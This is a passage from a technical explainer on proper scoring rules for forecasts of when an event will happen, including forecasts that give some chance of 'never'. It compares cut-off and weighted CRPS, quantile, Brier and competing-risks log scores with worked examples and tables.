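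In over 87% of cases, at least one of the 12 simulations stayed below the minor flood level all week, so the simulations could not provide a complete distribution of dates, but the cut-off score can be calculated without one.

| Flood level | 12 simulations: average penalty | 32 simulations: average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 3.291 hours | 3.736 hours |
| Moderate | 0.624 hours | 0.820 hours |
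| Major | 0.001 hours | 0.009 hours |

The smaller system did better at all three levels, and the differences were statistically significant after allowing for the similarity of forecasts issued close together. The major-flood result is weaker evidence than its p-value of 0.008 suggests, because both systems' penalties were close to zero. Penalties that small mean that both systems nearly always gave a major flood almost no chance and that major floods rarely occurred.

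### Weights that shrink over time

Instead of stopping abruptly, an evaluator can give later years less and less weight:

∫₀^∞ w(s) [F(s) − 1(t ≤ s)]² ds.

The rule stays proper with any weights w(s) that don't depend on the outcome, as Gneiting and Ranjan explain for the CRPS in general in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules* (2011). If the weights add up to a finite total, the penalty is finite too. With w(s) = e^(−0.02s), which falls by about 2% a year and adds up to 50, the penalty for an event after ten years is 5.8 for A and 3.0 for C.

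The weight w(s) can be read as the chance that the evaluation is still running after s years, if it has a 2% chance of ending each year. Jonkers and colleagues use this idea when observation stops at an unpredictable time, by averaging the cut-off score over the possible stopping times.

The weighted score also equals an ordinary CRPS on a stretched time axis, according to Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel (2022), in *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores*. With the weights above, year s moves to the point 50 × (1 − e^(−0.02s)), so year 10 moves to 9.1, year 100 to 43.2, and "never" to 50. Allen and colleagues show that such a score is strictly proper only if no two outcomes land on the same point. A hard cut-off at τ is therefore not strictly proper, because it puts every later date on τ. Shrinking weights keep all outcomes at separate points, so reporting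 the honest never share gives the best expected score.

The drawback of this axis is that it puts late points close together, with year 1,000 and "never" about three seconds apart. The next table gives the expected extra penalty for reporting B or C when A is right, under weights that shrink at different speeds.

| Yearly fall in the weights | Share of weight after year 100 | Extra penalty for reporting C | Extra penalty for reporting B |
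|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | 0.27 | 0.0002 |
| 2% | 13.5% | 1.19 | 0.0023 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 38.8 | 6.7 |

At 2%, the extra penalty for B is so small relative to chance variation that an evaluator would need roughly 26,000 unrelated questions, each followed for about 500 years, for the penalty to reach twice its standard error. Weights that decline more slowly make the difference between A and B matter, but only by putting nine tenths of the score in years that nobody alive today will see.

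The weighted sum also needs a common cut-off. If a question is still open in year 100, its later terms are unknown, and counting those terms only for events that have happened would repeat the mistake in *Countdown Regression*. With a cut-off, the shrinking weights in practice mainly affect how much the middle decades count.

### Quantiles that are "never"

Some forecasters give a few percentiles instead of a whole curve. If q is the forecast for the α-quantile and the event comes at t, the standard quantile penalty is

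α(t − q) if the event comes after q, and (1 − α)(q − t) if it comes before.

For a 90th percentile, the penalty is 0.9 for each year the event comes after the forecast date and 0.1 for each year it comes before. A's 90th percentile is "never", so its penalty is infinite if the event ever happens. To fix this, replace the forecast quantile q and the event date t with the horizon τ wherever either is later than τ. Taggart and colleagues prove that an honest quantile then still gives the best expected score, though quantiles that differ only beyond the horizon score the same.

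With a 100-year horizon, A's "never" counts as 100 years and C's 90th percentile is 46 years. If the event happens after ten years, A's penalty is 9.0 and C's is 3.6. If a century passes without the event, A has no penalty and C's is 48.6. If A is right, the average penalty is 6.4 for A and 13.3 for C.

A forecaster can enter "never" as any number beyond the horizon without changing the score. Taggart and colleagues did this with forecasts of when the wind in Sydney's Botany Bay would first exceed 15 knots in an 18-hour window. On days when the weather model predicted no such wind, they entered 1,000 hours. They used 2023 data to turn the model's single predicted times into ranges from the 25th to the 75th percentile, and the average penalty on 2024 forecasts fell from 6.02 hours to 2.66.

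The drawback is that one quantile gives very little information about the never share. Forecasters with never shares of 11% and 60% both give "never" as their 90th percentile and get the same penalty. A forecaster who holds B also gets that penalty, although B's 90th percentile is a date about 1,400 years away. Ties like these also mean that more data is needed to tell forecasters apart. In the product simulation with a six-month horizon, the forecaster who knew the first stage and the one who knew only the overall pattern had the same 90th percentile after the cut-off in about 97% of cases. Ten thousand products were not enough to separate them, but 500,000 were.

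### Why nobody can score a mean date

An evaluator can't fix the scoring of mean dates in this way. Forecast C has a mean of 20 years and gives a 0.7% probability to arrivals after year 100. Moving all of that 0.7% to year 10,000 raises the mean to 87 years. The two forecasts give identical probabilities for the first 100 years, so under any rule with a 100-year horizon, a given answer has the same expected score for both forecasters. Such a rule can't make 20 the best answer for one and 87 the best for the other.

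Taggart and colleagues prove this in general. Quantiles still work because cutting the curve at τ and then reading off a quantile gives the same result as reading off the quantile and then cutting it at τ. Means don't have this property. A never share makes the problem worse, since the mean wait is then infinite. An evaluator can still ask for the mean wait given that the event happens by τ, and apply squared error only when it does. But with τ at a century, A and C would both answer 19.3 years, so that question doesn't test the never share.

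### The Brier score at fixed dates

The simplest honest test of a never share is to ask for the chance that the event will have happened by a fixed date, wait until then and square the error:

Brier score = [F(τ) − 1(t ≤ τ)]².

The weather forecaster Glenn Brier proposed this score in 1950, and the cut-off CRPS adds it up over every date until the horizon. At 100 years, A's penalty is 0.04 if the event has happened and 0.63 if it hasn't, while C's is almost 0 if it has and 0.99 if it hasn't. The penalty can't exceed 1, so a single surprise can't ruin a forecaster's average as it can under the log rule.

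The score measures the accuracy of S(τ), the forecast probability that the event has not happened by time τ. S(τ) is an upper limit on the probability that the event never happens. Asking about several dates shows whether the forecaster expects the survival curve to level off. An evaluator can score each answer separately, and the results are easy to understand.

Like the log penalty, the Brier score becomes improper if questions that never close are dropped, and the same fix works. Zobolas and colleagues give a formula for the size of the error. In their example, there is a 20% chance that the event never happens and a 20% chance that observation never ends. The true chance of no event by time 2 is 30.8%, but a forecaster gets the best average Brier score by answering 20.5%. For later dates, the best-scoring answer falls towards zero.

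*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that the scoring rule used on Good Judgment Open and several related sites was not proper. A forecaster could expect a better score by entering a much higher probability than they believed.

Averaging a forecaster's penalties over the time a question stays open can reward understating the chance that the event won't happen. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening in the first half of a year and another 20% in the second, and the question closes as soon as it happens. The honest forecast at the start is 40%. But the first forecast counts for the whole average if the event comes in the first half, and for only half of it otherwise. The forecaster's best first answer is therefore 50%.

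### Scoring the causes of never

The rules so far treat "not yet" as one outcome. If something can visibly and permanently prevent the event, such as extinction or a proof of impossibility, an evaluator can score that as a separate outcome. Guan (2021), in *A Proper Scoring Rule for Validation of Competing Risks Models*, extends the log rule to several competing outcomes. If outcome j happens first, at time t, the penalty is −ln f_j(t), where f_j is the density the forecast gave to that outcome. If nothing has happened when observation ends at τ, the penalty is −ln S(τ), where S(τ) is now the forecast chance that none of the outcomes has happened by τ.

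Guan proves that only the true probabilities give the best expected score, as long as the time when observation ends is unrelated to the outcome. In the proof, a forecast's expected extra penalty, compared with forecasting the true probabilities, equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and forecast distributions of what the evaluator observes. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

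Alberge, Maladière and colleagues (2024), in *Survival Models*, use a simpler score that doesn't require densities. The forecaster gives a probability that each outcome will have happened first by a fixed date, and a probability that none will have happened. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Alberge and colleagues prove that this rule is strictly proper if the evaluator correctly adjusts for cases that drop out of observation. They note that the Brier score was extended to competing outcomes in 2011.

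This form can distinguish between two forecasts that give the same probability that the event never happens, such as Forecast A and the race in which the event arrives at 5% a year and a visible permanent block arrives at 1.25% a year.

| Position at year 50 | A: probability | A: penalty | Race: probability | Race: penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event has happened | 73.4% | 0.31 | 76.5% | 0.27 |
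| Permanent block came first | 0% | infinite | 19.1% | 1.65 |
| Neither | 26.6% | 1.33 | 4.4% | 3.13 |

After fifty years with neither, the forecaster who expected a visible block is well behind the one who thought the event might be impossible.

The rule can only score causes that leave a record, so it cannot account for an event that is impossible for reasons nobody has discovered. The evaluator must also decide beforehand what counts as permanent, because if a ban is recorded as a block and later repealed, every forecast will have been scored against the wrong outcome.

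### Choosing a rule

| Rule | What it needs | What it can show about the never share | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CRPS | The whole curve and the date of the event | Nothing | Infinite for any never share above zero |
| CRPS cut off at τ | The curve up to τ | Whether S(τ), its upper limit, is about right | Doesn't separate never from after τ |
| CRPS with shrinking weights | The whole curve, and a common cut-off in practice | The right share scores best in principle | The difference is tiny unless distant years dominate the score |
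| Cut-off quantile score | One or more percentiles | Whether S(τ) is above or below a few levels | Different never shares often tie |
| Squared error of the mean date | A finite mean | Nothing | No version is proper with a cut-off |
| Brier score at fixed dates | One probability for each date | The same as the cut-off CRPS, at those dates only | Ignores timing between the dates; improper if open questions drop out |
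| Log penalty with a cut-off | The density up to τ, and S(τ) | The same upper limit, with a harsher penalty for leaving it near zero | Infinite if the forecast ruled out what happened |
| Log rule for competing outcomes | A probability for each cause as well as for arrival | The parts of the share that come from visible, permanent causes | Can't score undiscovered impossibility |
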